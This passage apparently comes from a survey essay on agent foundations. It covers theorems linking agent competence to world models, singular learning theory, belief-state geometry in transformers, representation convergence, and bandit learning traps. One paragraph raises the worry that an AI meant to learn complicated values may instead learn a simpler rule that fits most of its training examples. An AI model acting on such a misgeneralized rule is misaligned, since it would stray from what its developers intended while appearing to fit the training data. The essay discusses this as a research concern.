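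Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle partial observation differently. They assume that the world can return to an earlier starting point, as a video game can, so an outsider can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of what it will observe, which is closer to what an agent could learn from its own experience. Allowing approximate resets adds a small, bounded error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

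### Goals with only two alternatives

The either-or goals in the original proof are enormous when written out formally, though they look simple in words. A goal about 50 flushes has to list every order in which jams and successes could occur, which comes to 2^50 sequences, about 10^15. Cifuentes calls the number of sequences in a goal its width, and shows that goals of width two are enough.

Suppose we want to estimate p, the probability that driving a jammed pump restarts it, and the true value is 0.2. We give the agent two options. The first is to flush now and then have each of its next r drives of a jammed pump restart it. The second is to drive now and then have the next 50 such drives all fail. The best possible chances of success are 0.2^r for the first option and 0.8^50 for the second, so an optimal agent chooses the first at r = 6 but the second at r = 7. From these choices we can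 infer that p⁶ ≥ (1 − p)⁵⁰ and p⁷ ≤ (1 − p)⁵⁰, which places p between about 0.184 and 0.201.

The error of this method shrinks as (log n)/n, while the original general bound shrinks as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.0009 and 0.01 at n = 10,000. Cifuentes proves the faster rate for deterministic agents with δ below one half, though he thinks the method probably works for any δ. He regards the result as a clear improvement because the agent has to be good at far fewer and simpler goals.

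The goals are simpler in form, but an agent meets the premise only if it makes nearly the best choice between two outcomes that almost never happen. The chance that 50 drives in a row will fail, for example, is about 1 in 70,000. A practical agent might reasonably ignore such tiny chances and still do well at everything anyone asked of it, and the theorem would not apply to that agent. Testing whether an agent meets the premise would also take an enormous number of trials. In the original queries, by contrast, one of the alternatives always has at least an even chance.

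### Competence that varies from place to place

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the premise that an agent has one failure rate for all goals. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, and the effect of a small weakness can compound over a long task. Suppose an agent achieves each sub-goal with 99% of the best possible probability. Over 11 sub-goals, its chance of success falls to about 89.5% of the best possible, just short of the 90% that a δ of 0.1 requires. Over 101 sub-goals, it falls to about 36%.

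They prove a general version for deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below one there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than δ allows. This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But Richens and colleagues also argue that a fixed δ implies an arbitrarily accurate model as the depth grows, and among agents of this type only the optimal ones can meet a fixed δ below one at every depth.

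Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. An agent that shops online might have to predict the result of submitting a checkout form accurately, while knowing little about pages it never visits. Their method uses goals whose best chance of success depends only on the chosen transition, and bounds the error for that transition alone:

error ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

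With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.037, half the original bound. However, 0.031 of it comes from the second term, which doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. Their certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, because it has to check that this value lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. So the algorithm can certify an agent's knowledge of a step only if the tester already knows its true probability.

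A theorist who takes the model as given can describe an agent more realistically by letting the model's accuracy vary across parts of the world than by assuming a single error bound for all of it. This also makes the learning process harder to ignore, since the agent's experience is likely to determine which parts of its model are accurate.

### Where the competence comes from

None of these proofs involves training. They assume the agent is competent in its actual environment, and it normally has to learn that competence. The agent from the earlier example is convinced that it is in world C, where flushing hardly ever clears a jam. When asked to restart a jammed pump at the next step, it drives and succeeds with probability 0.2, although flushing would have succeeded with probability 0.8. Its δ is therefore at least 0.75. If the goal is to do this for three jams in a row, its chance of success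 is 1/64 of the best possible.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant of the theorem for agents like this one. It assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model. For the agent that believes in world C, the procedure would return a probability of about 0.1 that flushing clears a jam. The variant does not require competence in the real world, but it assumes that the agent has a model and does not establish whether that model is true.

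The original theorem lets a theorist replace the assumption "the agent has a reasonable world model" with "the agent is competent", which Richens and colleagues consider easier to defend because people can measure competence. This is important support for the given-model assumption, because the theorem guarantees a model that is accurate for every state and action, including actions the agent seldom takes. An outsider could measure competence for the pump, but for Altair's machine with 50 parts they would have to question the agent about some 10^15 states. A measurement also covers only the world as it was at the time, so it guarantees nothing about a pump that later switches to a different table.

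If competence requires an accurate world model, as the theorem implies, then becoming competent is at least as hard as learning one. In Kosoy's password game, for example, no agent is competent at every goal until it has the password. Results about what agents can learn therefore limit which agents the theorem could apply to. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that the difficulty of learning how the world works limits how general an agent can be.

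The theorems also require that the agent can reach every state from every other, because the queries depend on repeated attempts. They therefore don't cover worlds with traps.

### A model that can be recovered and a model that is stored

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

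The difference is easiest to see in a device that looks up its answers in a table. The table has 51 rows, one for each value of k from 0 to 50. Rows 0 to 24 contain "drive" and rows 25 to 50 contain "flush". The device answers all our queries about flushing a running pump perfectly, and we can work out from its answers that the probability of a jam is about 0.5. But no row contains that number and the device never calculates with it, so someone who looked inside for a model of the pump would find only a list of words.

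Virgo and colleagues go further and treat a model as an observer's interpretation. In their version of the good regulator theorem, an observer chooses a set of acceptable conditions for an agent and its environment together. If the two can stay within those conditions forever, the observer can always describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial. A pump motor that is always on might be described as believing only that the pump is in some acceptable state, and nothing it senses would ever change that belief. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple robots and simulated creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. Because the theorem is so general, it implies little about any particular agent.

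A large enough variety of tasks makes lookup tables impractical. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* assumes that an action that works in one situation is likely to work in similar ones. An agent with limited memory can then store good responses to a sample of situations and, in a new situation, reuse the response to the most similar one. This fails if the world is so varied that most situations are unlike anything in memory. Training or evolution would then favor an agent that works out what state the world is in and then calculates a response to it.

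This argument is informal and assumes that the selection process can find such a design. Its author considers the need for world modeling a strong consequence, but hesitates to conclude that the agent must also search for actions that serve a goal. The recovery theorems don't show that it must either, because a table of 51 rows is enough to answer the queries about one transition. An agent that could handle every goal of depth 101 would need something more compact than a table, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But nobody has proved that the compact form must be a stored model with a planner.

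Even the complete recovered table omits things a theorist might want from a world model. Suppose the pump's pressure and temperature always change together within a single step. The transition probabilities are the same whether pressure affects temperature or the reverse, so an agent can achieve every goal in this world without knowing which. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent would need this causal knowledge to adapt if the world changed, for example if someone fitted a cooler. Cifuentes writes in an online introduction that he would like to find a more general definition of a world model.

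The kind of world model a theorist needs depends on the theorem. To prove what a competent agent could achieve with a new goal, the theorist only needs the agent's choices to encode the transition probabilities. A proof about how the agent plans, or about which internal variable a goal refers to, requires a stored model with a known structure, which the agent's competence does not guarantee.

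## Whether equal predictions mean the same concepts inside

Neither an agent's competence nor the accuracy of its predictions determines how it stores its world model. Suppose two programs forecast the positions of the eight planets equally well. One stores a separate fitted orbit for each planet. The other stores Newton's law of gravity, along with the Sun's mass and each planet's current position and velocity. Astronomers then discover a planet four times as far from the Sun as Earth. The second program can work out that the new planet takes eight years to orbit the Sun, since the square of a planet's period in years equals the cube of its distance from the Sun in multiples of Earth's distance. The first program has no stored orbit for the new planet, so it gives no answer.

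A third program might also use Newton's law but describe positions by angles and distances instead of grid coordinates. It makes the same predictions as the second program for every planet, old or new, but stores different numbers in memory. So models that make the same predictions about familiar cases can differ on new ones, and even models that make the same predictions about every case can have different representations, the internal states that stand for things in the world.

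### How a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions

Some researchers believe that understanding a network's internal structure requires understanding its training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, so good test results cannot guarantee safety. As evidence that data shapes structure, the paper cites experiments in which small language models learned pairs of adjacent words first, then longer sequences, and then more complex patterns such as matching nested parentheses.

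Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes part of this process mathematically. It models a Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of a network's parameters. A setting's loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answers. By Bayes' rule, each setting's weight after n examples is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL). The learner's belief in a solution is the total weight of the settings close to it.

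This total depends on how many of those settings do nearly as well as the best one. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, w, whose best value is zero. If moving away from zero adds w² to the loss, the added loss stays below 0.0001 for any w between −0.01 and 0.01. If it adds w⁴, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings whose added loss is below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Solutions with a smaller λ are simpler, in that fewer details have to be exactly right. In an ordinary statistical model, where each parameter has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of parameters.

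After n examples, only settings whose added loss is below about 1/n keep much of their weight. These settings have a volume of about n^(−λ), so the solution's total weight is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is

score = nL + λ ln n

The learner assigns most of its probability to the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 15.

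| Examples | Score of the simple solution | Score of the accurate solution | Which the learner favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144.5 | 203.6 | simple |
| 8,000 | 924.9 | 934.8 | simple |
| 10,000 | 1,146.1 | 1,138.2 | accurate |
| 20,000 | 2,249.5 | 2,148.6 | accurate |

The scores are equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. The odds shift abruptly around that point. Ignoring smaller terms in the theory, they are about 19,000 to one in favor of the simple solution at 8,000 examples and about 2,700 to one in favor of the accurate solution at 10,000.

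The two solutions make very similar predictions. A learner with a loss of 0.11 typically gives the correct answer a probability of 0.896, and one with a loss of 0.10 gives it 0.905. Someone who checked only the forecasts could hardly tell which solution a learner had found, although one is much more complex than the other and may work differently. To tell them apart, they would also need to know how much data the learner had seen.

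If two solutions have exactly the same loss, more data never favors the more complex one. If their complexities, λ, are 5 and 15, the odds after 1,000 examples are 10^30 to one for the simpler solution. This suggests that Bayesian learners with the same network and the same kind of data will settle on the same solution. But λ depends on the network's parameters and the source of the data. A solution that is simple for one architecture may be complex for another, so the formula does not imply that all learners will settle on the same one.

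Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent on small batches of data (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), which need not find the settings that Bayes' rule favors. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to infer linear rules from examples. The networks first approached a solution that generalized and had a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorized and had a higher estimated λ. More training had a similar effect to giving a Bayesian learner more data. The experiment supports using the theory as a guide to SGD, but it covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that the theory applies to SGD in general.

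In that experiment, the simpler solution was the one that generalized. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the reverse case, in which developers try to teach an AI a complicated set of values and it learns a simpler rule that fits most of the training examples. Even if the intended behavior had the lowest possible loss, an AI trained on limited data might learn the simpler rule. With enough data it would learn the intended behavior, but using the formula to calculate how much requires estimates of the losses and the complexities.

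They also consider the objection that developers have managed well enough by trial and error. They reply that steam engines began that way too, but as engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to official investigations, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. This is a reason to want a theory before AI systems operate in conditions far from their training, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory will be the one that works.

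### When the world model is not a separate part

A solution with a low score need not contain a world model as a distinct component. Critics of agent foundations say that much of the field's earlier work assumed it would. On their account, researchers expected to be able to detach an AI's decision process from its world model and connect it to a different one. They also expected the decision process to have a much shorter description than the world model, and to approach a simple decision theory as AI became more powerful. The critics argue that large language models contradict all of this, because one network both models the world and makes decisions, and it learns concepts such as "hypothesis" and "causality" during training in the same way as any other concept.

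The AI researcher Beren Millidge explains why learned systems might turn out this way in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). In a fully separated design, a planner uses the world model to predict the results of actions and a reward function to rank them, and an engineer can replace any one of the three without changing the others. This makes the agent flexible, but planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. Many reinforcement learners instead learn directly which action to take or how valuable each situation is.

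For example, an agent could learn the rule "drive the pump while it runs and flush it when it jams" without storing any probabilities. The rule is best if each step that ends with the pump running earns one unit and flushing is free. Now suppose each flush subtracts five units. The rule requires a flush on one step in nine, so it earns 8/9 − 5/9, or 1/3 of a unit per step, while always driving earns 2/3. An agent with the pump's table and a planner could calculate that always driving is now better and change its policy at once, but an agent with only the rule would have to learn again.

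Training on a single reward can also remove information from the world model. If the valve's temperature doesn't affect whether the pump runs, a network trained only to keep the pump running may not record it. Someone who later wanted the agent to keep the valve cool could not then recover the temperature by inspecting the network. *Orthogonality is expensive* treats full separation as one end of a range. Systems built for one narrow task gain most from mixing the parts, while systems that must pursue many goals gain most from keeping them separate. People and current AI systems fall somewhere in between.

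This argument is about efficiency, so it doesn't show that separation is impossible. It is also consistent with the proof that an agent competent at enough goals must encode the world's transition probabilities in its choices. An agent with more goals must preserve more facts, even if it doesn't store them in one place. The objection is more serious for theorems about an agent's internal parts. If a theorem about Dovetail's ideal agent relied on being able to replace the agent's world model while keeping its values and planning process fixed, the theorem might not apply to a learned network, however good the network's predictions were.

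The critics claim that nobody can separate reasoning from knowledge in a language model, which is a stronger claim than Millidge makes. Establishing the critics' claim would take experiments on networks, and some experiments have found parts of a world model that researchers can read fairly directly.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes they had designed, so they knew exactly what an ideal predictor would have to track. One of their illustrative examples is a process that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. A predictor that knows these rules still has to work out where the process is in this cycle. Its probabilities for the possible positions make up its belief state.

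Suppose the predictor has just started and sees 01. The next symbol must be the random bit, so it is 0 with probability one half, and the symbol after that is certain to be 0. If the predictor sees 10 instead, there are two equally likely explanations. If the 0 was the random bit, the next two symbols will be 0 and 1. If the 1 was the random bit, the next symbol will be 1, followed by a new random bit. The next symbol is therefore again 0 with probability one half, but the symbol after that is 0 with probability only one quarter.

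| Symbols seen | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the symbol after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A network trained only to predict the next symbol could treat these two histories alike for one step, but if it discarded the difference, its predictions would be worse a step later. An ideal predictor therefore needs to distinguish any two histories that imply different futures. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) lists several fields that arrived at this idea independently, including reinforcement learning, where researchers define a state by what it predicts. The paper looks for such states in transformers trained on interacting agents.

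To find the belief states, Shai and colleagues examined the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer updates and passes to the next. They used linear regression to look for weighted sums of these numbers that matched the ideal predictor's probabilities. One of their processes has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64 numbers. It emerged gradually during training, and the match persisted when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

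A second process outputs two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An ideal predictor of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Differences in next-bit forecasts explained the network's distances much less well (R² of 0.31). The network had kept information about later bits, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

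These results imply that if two networks predict the whole future perfectly, both must preserve the information in the belief state, however they learned it. That requires more than matching next-symbol predictions, but the networks need not represent the same mechanism. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same observations, and the belief states Shai and colleagues looked for belong to the smallest of them. For example, if a real pump jams because of pebbles, but a simpler mechanism would produce the same observations, a perfect predictor need not represent the pebbles.

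A perfect predictor also doesn't have to arrange the belief states in the same way. Shai and colleagues mention that Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the two-bit task perfectly, and its belief states did not appear as weighted sums of its internal numbers. So the simple arrangement in the trained networks came from how they learned rather than how well they predicted. The location of the belief states varied even among trained networks. Regression could recover them from the final layer for the process with three hidden states, but had to combine all the layers for the two-bit task.

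*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) looks for the causes of this arrangement in how a transformer's architecture limits its belief updates. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests larger, existing language models that had no training on the processes in question. After they had read at least 15,000 symbols from a hidden process, linear regression could recover the ideal predictor's beliefs from the models' internal activity. The tests include controls for the possibility that the models only track the probabilities of the next symbol.

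The language models had to infer the process while reading, so the result suggests that belief states are not limited to small networks trained on one source. Researchers can check for belief states only when they can calculate the ideal predictor's beliefs. The original experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. Nobody has a general rule for which beliefs it would discard. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the belief states they found to carry out Bayesian updates.

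### Whether different networks converge

Belief-state experiments compare a network with an ideal predictor, while other research compares networks with one another, including networks trained on different kinds of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are different kinds of data about the same world, such as photographs and captions.

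Their main measure is how much two networks overlap in which items they represent as similar. Suppose a vision network represents 1,024 photographs as lists of numbers and a language model does the same with their captions. For each photograph, we find the ten others closest to it in the vision network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the item scores 0.3, and the networks' score is the average over all items. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, and two whose closest items always matched would score 1.

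Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, training goals and data. Those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. The researchers also compared how vision networks represent photographs with how language models represent the captions. More capable language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was 0.16, which is well above chance and far from full agreement. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

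They suggest that representations converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a good representation if one exists, and networks tend toward simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for learners that adjust their representations until the similarity of two items equals a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio between how often the items occur together and how often they would by chance. If rust and water appear together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is ln 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one photograph and exactly one caption, the frequencies are the same in both kinds of data, so a learner of photographs and a learner of captions end up with the same similarities.

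This argument takes the learner's training goal as a premise, so it doesn't show that the learning process is irrelevant. It also requires captions that lose no information, but the caption "a pump" fits many different photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data contain different information and that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge. They add that convergence may partly reflect researchers' preference for systems that think like people and the limited range of computer hardware.

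### What the similarity scores measure

Several groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) found that some similarity measures rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared have nothing in common. Representations with more dimensions can look alike by chance. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, which tends to raise the score of the best match.

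To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions among the photographs and recalculated the best match each time. A score counts only if it is above a threshold, normally the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. They then divided the excess by the largest excess possible. If the threshold is 0.5 and the real pairs score 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

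Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For agreement about nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

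Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether networks agree much even on nearest neighbors. With only 1,024 photographs, two networks may both match one car with another because there is no better option. With millions, a vision network might choose a car in the same pose, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

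Larger collections make the test harder for any pair of networks, but scores held up much better for pairs trained on the same kind of data, staying between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language networks still matched on broad neighborhoods, such as the closest 1% of all items. They grouped items into similar categories but arranged the items within each category differently. Longer captions, up to several paragraphs, narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

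The trend linking language models' capability to their agreement with vision networks also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and checked whether a line fitted to the older ones predicted the newer ones' agreement. When capability was measured by four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average agreement for all of them. With two measures closer to ordinary language prediction, part of the trend continued.

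*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader form of convergence than agreement about close neighbors. Its method links all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks share. After the same correction for chance, more capable networks generally had more links in common. Agreement fell when a shared link also had to have a similar length in both networks. The strictest setting gives almost no credit for lengths that differ by even 1%, so failing that test rules out near-identical distances but not a rougher similarity.

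These findings are compatible. Different networks often represent the same things as similar, especially at a coarse level and when they learned from the same kind of data. Their fine distinctions and exact distances match less well. A theorist who assumes a given world model may therefore be able to ignore some differences between learners, but still has to specify whether they learned from pictures or text.

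Critics of the Platonic hypothesis point out that the networks all learned from photographs, text and other records that people made at a human scale. The networks may agree because they are converging on patterns in those records, not because there is only one good way to describe the world. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that one would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. A learner with very different senses, or with data from very different scales, might find other concepts more useful, but none of the experiments included such a learner.

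### The same outputs from different structures

Networks can produce similar outputs even when their internal representations are quite different. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues that found this. Goldstein's hand-built transformer is a precise example of it.

Such differences can affect what an agent predicts after it learns more, in ways nobody could foresee from its original predictions alone. Suppose two networks forecast the readings of two gauges on the same pipe. One calculates the pressure in the pipe once and uses the result for both gauges, while the other calculates it separately for each. At first, their forecasts are identical. The pressure then rises for a new reason, and a developer retrains both networks on readings from only the first gauge. If the retraining changes the calculation of pressure, the first network will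 also correct its forecast for the second gauge, but the other may not.

A high similarity score also doesn't show that two programs use the same concepts, because the score depends on which items are tested. Suppose the program with eight stored orbits and the program with Newton's law both represent the planets in order of distance from the Sun. Each planet then has the same neighbors in both programs, so they get a perfect score on a nearest-neighbor test. They still give different answers about the ninth planet, because the program with stored orbits has no law to apply to it.

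*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem, which philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a camera shows a pebble, but also when it shows a small nut on a dark night. The state might represent pebbles and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "pebbles or nuts in the dark". According to the paper, methods based on statistical association cannot solve this problem because they only record which inputs and internal states occur together. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

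The two interpretations imply different behavior when an agent has to keep pebbles out of a valve and a nut falls toward it at night. If the state stands for pebbles alone, the agent has made a mistake that better lighting would correct, but if it stands for either a pebble or a nut, the agent may be doing exactly what its goal requires. The experiments on belief states and on converging networks do not show which interpretation is correct. They also do not test mediation and redundancy, the two conditions under which Wentworth and Lorell proved that one agent's concept is a function of another's. A theorist applying that result to a trained network would have to check both conditions for the particular concept, even if the network's forecasts were perfect.

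## When the agent's own choices limit what it learns

The pump agent that believed in world C forecast everything it saw correctly but never discovered that flushing clears jams. An agent can get stuck in this way even if it is much less sure of its mistake. Suppose a slot machine has two levers, and the agent knows that lever one pays a coin half the time. Lever two actually pays with probability 0.8. The agent believes that lever two is either generous, paying with probability 0.8, or stingy, paying with probability 0.2. It gives the first possibility a weight of 2/9 and the second a weight of 7/9, so its overall probability that lever two will pay is

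(2/9 × 0.8) + (7/9 × 0.2) = 1/3

An agent that maximizes its next reward pulls lever one, because it expects half a coin from lever one and a third of a coin from lever two. It learns nothing about lever two from the result, so it still expects a third of a coin from it and pulls lever one again. Its forecasts of what it sees stay correct forever, but over 1,000 pulls it collects about 500 coins when it could have collected about 800.

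This is consistent with the theorem on merging of opinions, which covers only the data an agent gets. But an agent has to compare what it is doing with what it could do instead in order to plan. The error also matters if the agent's goal changes. If someone asked it to make the machine pay out as rarely as possible, it would switch to lever two, and the machine would pay out four times in five.

### Settling too early

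Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that planning ahead does not always prevent this mistake. He considered a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of several prices. Even if the seller experiments optimally, taking an unlimited future into account, he may settle permanently on the wrong price.

The slot machine shows why. Suppose the agent discounts future coins by a factor γ < 1 per pull. Trying lever two costs it about 0.17 coins on average, but might reveal that the lever is generous. Each payout multiplies the odds that the lever is generous by four, and each failure divides them by four. The optimal plan is to pull lever two until failures outnumber payouts by some number c, then return to lever one. If lever two is generous, the agent will still eventually abandon it with probability (0.2/0.8)^c.

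| Discount factor γ | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up (c) | Chance of abandoning the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (it never tries lever two) | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.4% |

Once the agent gives up on lever two, it gets no more evidence about it and never goes back. With γ at 0.99, it gives up when the odds against the lever being generous reach 56 to 1, which is a sensible time to stop. But one generous lever in sixteen will produce results bad enough to make the agent give up.

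*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) generalized Rothschild's result to discounted problems with more levers and other kinds of payout. The result depends on discounting, because the corresponding rule without discounting does learn completely, according to a 1981 proof by Kelly cited in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019). *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) points out that when there is discounting and the levers carry no information about each other, the optimal strategy has infinite expected regret in the long run.

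Sometimes, though, an agent can learn about the actions it doesn't take from the ones it does. If the agent knew that the two levers' probabilities always add up to 1.3, it could infer from lever one that lever two pays with probability 0.8. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) studies agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated reward. It shows that their average regret is sure to approach zero, whatever data they start with, if and only if the true world has no decoy. A decoy is another world in the hypothesis class where some action that is inferior in the true world has the same expected reward, but is the best action available. A machine whose second lever pays with probability below 0.5 is a decoy for ours, since lever one pays with probability 0.5 on both machines but is the better lever only on the decoy.

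Decoys are common. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), agents of this kind typically have some chance of failing when they choose among a fixed set of levers, and that chance can remain substantial even if they start with many samples of each lever. A theorist who assumes that an agent's model is right about an action therefore needs either a reason to think the agent tried it or a known regularity that links it to actions the agent did try.

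### Several agents with false beliefs

Two agents can even hold contradictory beliefs that neither will ever see evidence against. Suppose two tenants share a rattling pump. If either sends the landlord an anonymous complaint, he will fix the pump and bill only one of them 5 units. The repair is worth 3 units to each tenant. Each is certain that he would be billed, so neither complains. The landlord therefore never chooses whom to bill, and both tenants continue to predict their daily lives correctly.

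At least one of the tenants must be wrong about the landlord's policy. If the landlord would bill the first tenant with probability q, the first tenant has reason to stay silent only if 5q is at least 3, which means q is at least 0.6, and the second only if q is at most 0.4. If both knew the actual policy, at least one of them would complain.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this kind of situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would really do. Levine and Fudenberg also stated a theorem giving conditions under which the two kinds of equilibrium lead to the same outcome. Kamada (2010) found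 a counterexample to it and proved a replacement in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

Acting on a false belief sometimes corrects it. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, compare the tenants' kind of error with that of a policymaker who adopts a bad policy because he wrongly expects it to work, then learns from the results that he was mistaken. Similarly, an agent that overrates lever two will pull it and discover the error, while an agent that underrates it may not. The errors left in an experienced agent's model are therefore systematic, and are likely to be concentrated on options that the agent wrongly considers poor. This matters to a theorist who wants to describe them with a single error parameter.

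Players may have other evidence about what they haven't seen. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that self-confirming equilibrium leaves out what players know about one another's interests. If the tenants knew that the landlord would lose money by billing the first tenant, the second could work out that the bill would come to him, and the first would complain. Like the rule that the levers' probabilities add up to 1.3, this knowledge would let them infer something they haven't seen.

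### Traps

Both levers stay available however long the agent ignores them, so it would eventually correct its mistake if it experimented occasionally. But experimenting doesn't help if the first experiment can do permanent harm. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two worlds with two actions, a and b. In the first world, the agent earns one unit per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes b, it earns nothing from then on. In the second world, the effects of a and b are swapped.

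The agent can't tell the two worlds apart before its first action, so it chooses a with the same probability x in both. Suppose it acts for 1,000 steps. In the second world, it loses all 1,000 units with probability x, so its expected regret is at least 1,000x. In the first world, its expected regret is at least 1,000(1 − x). These bounds add up to 1,000, so every policy has an expected regret of at least 500 units in at least one of the worlds. Over T steps the bound is T/2, so the average regret per step in that world is at least 1/2 however long the agent runs.

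The agent has a perfect world model after one step, whichever action it takes, but the model may come too late to be useful. So assuming that the model is now accurate does not determine whether the agent can still achieve anything with it.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

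A prior does determine what to do. An agent that gives the first world a weight of 0.9 should take action a, with an expected loss of 100 units out of 1,000, but it will lose everything if it is in the second world. The best policy can also be very hard to calculate in larger problems. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that once traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, including when there are only a few hypotheses and all are deterministic. She adds that traps are especially common when an agent deals with other agents that have memories. For example, if tenants can't make their landlord forget a complaint, complaining is irreversible.

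### Priors that never wash out

An agent that believes strongly enough that a trap exists may never test whether it does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) used this to show that AIXI can follow almost any policy, depending on its prior. The result undermined Hutter's earlier claims for AIXI.

They start with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pulling lever one, and with AIXI's usual mixture of all computable environments. They then add a "hell" environment. For as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, this environment behaves exactly as the usual mixture predicts. At the first departure from the policy, reward drops to zero and stays there. The new prior combines the two:

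new prior = ½ × (hell environment) + ε/2 × (usual mixture)

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, though it still gives every computable environment positive weight and so counts as open-minded by the usual standard.

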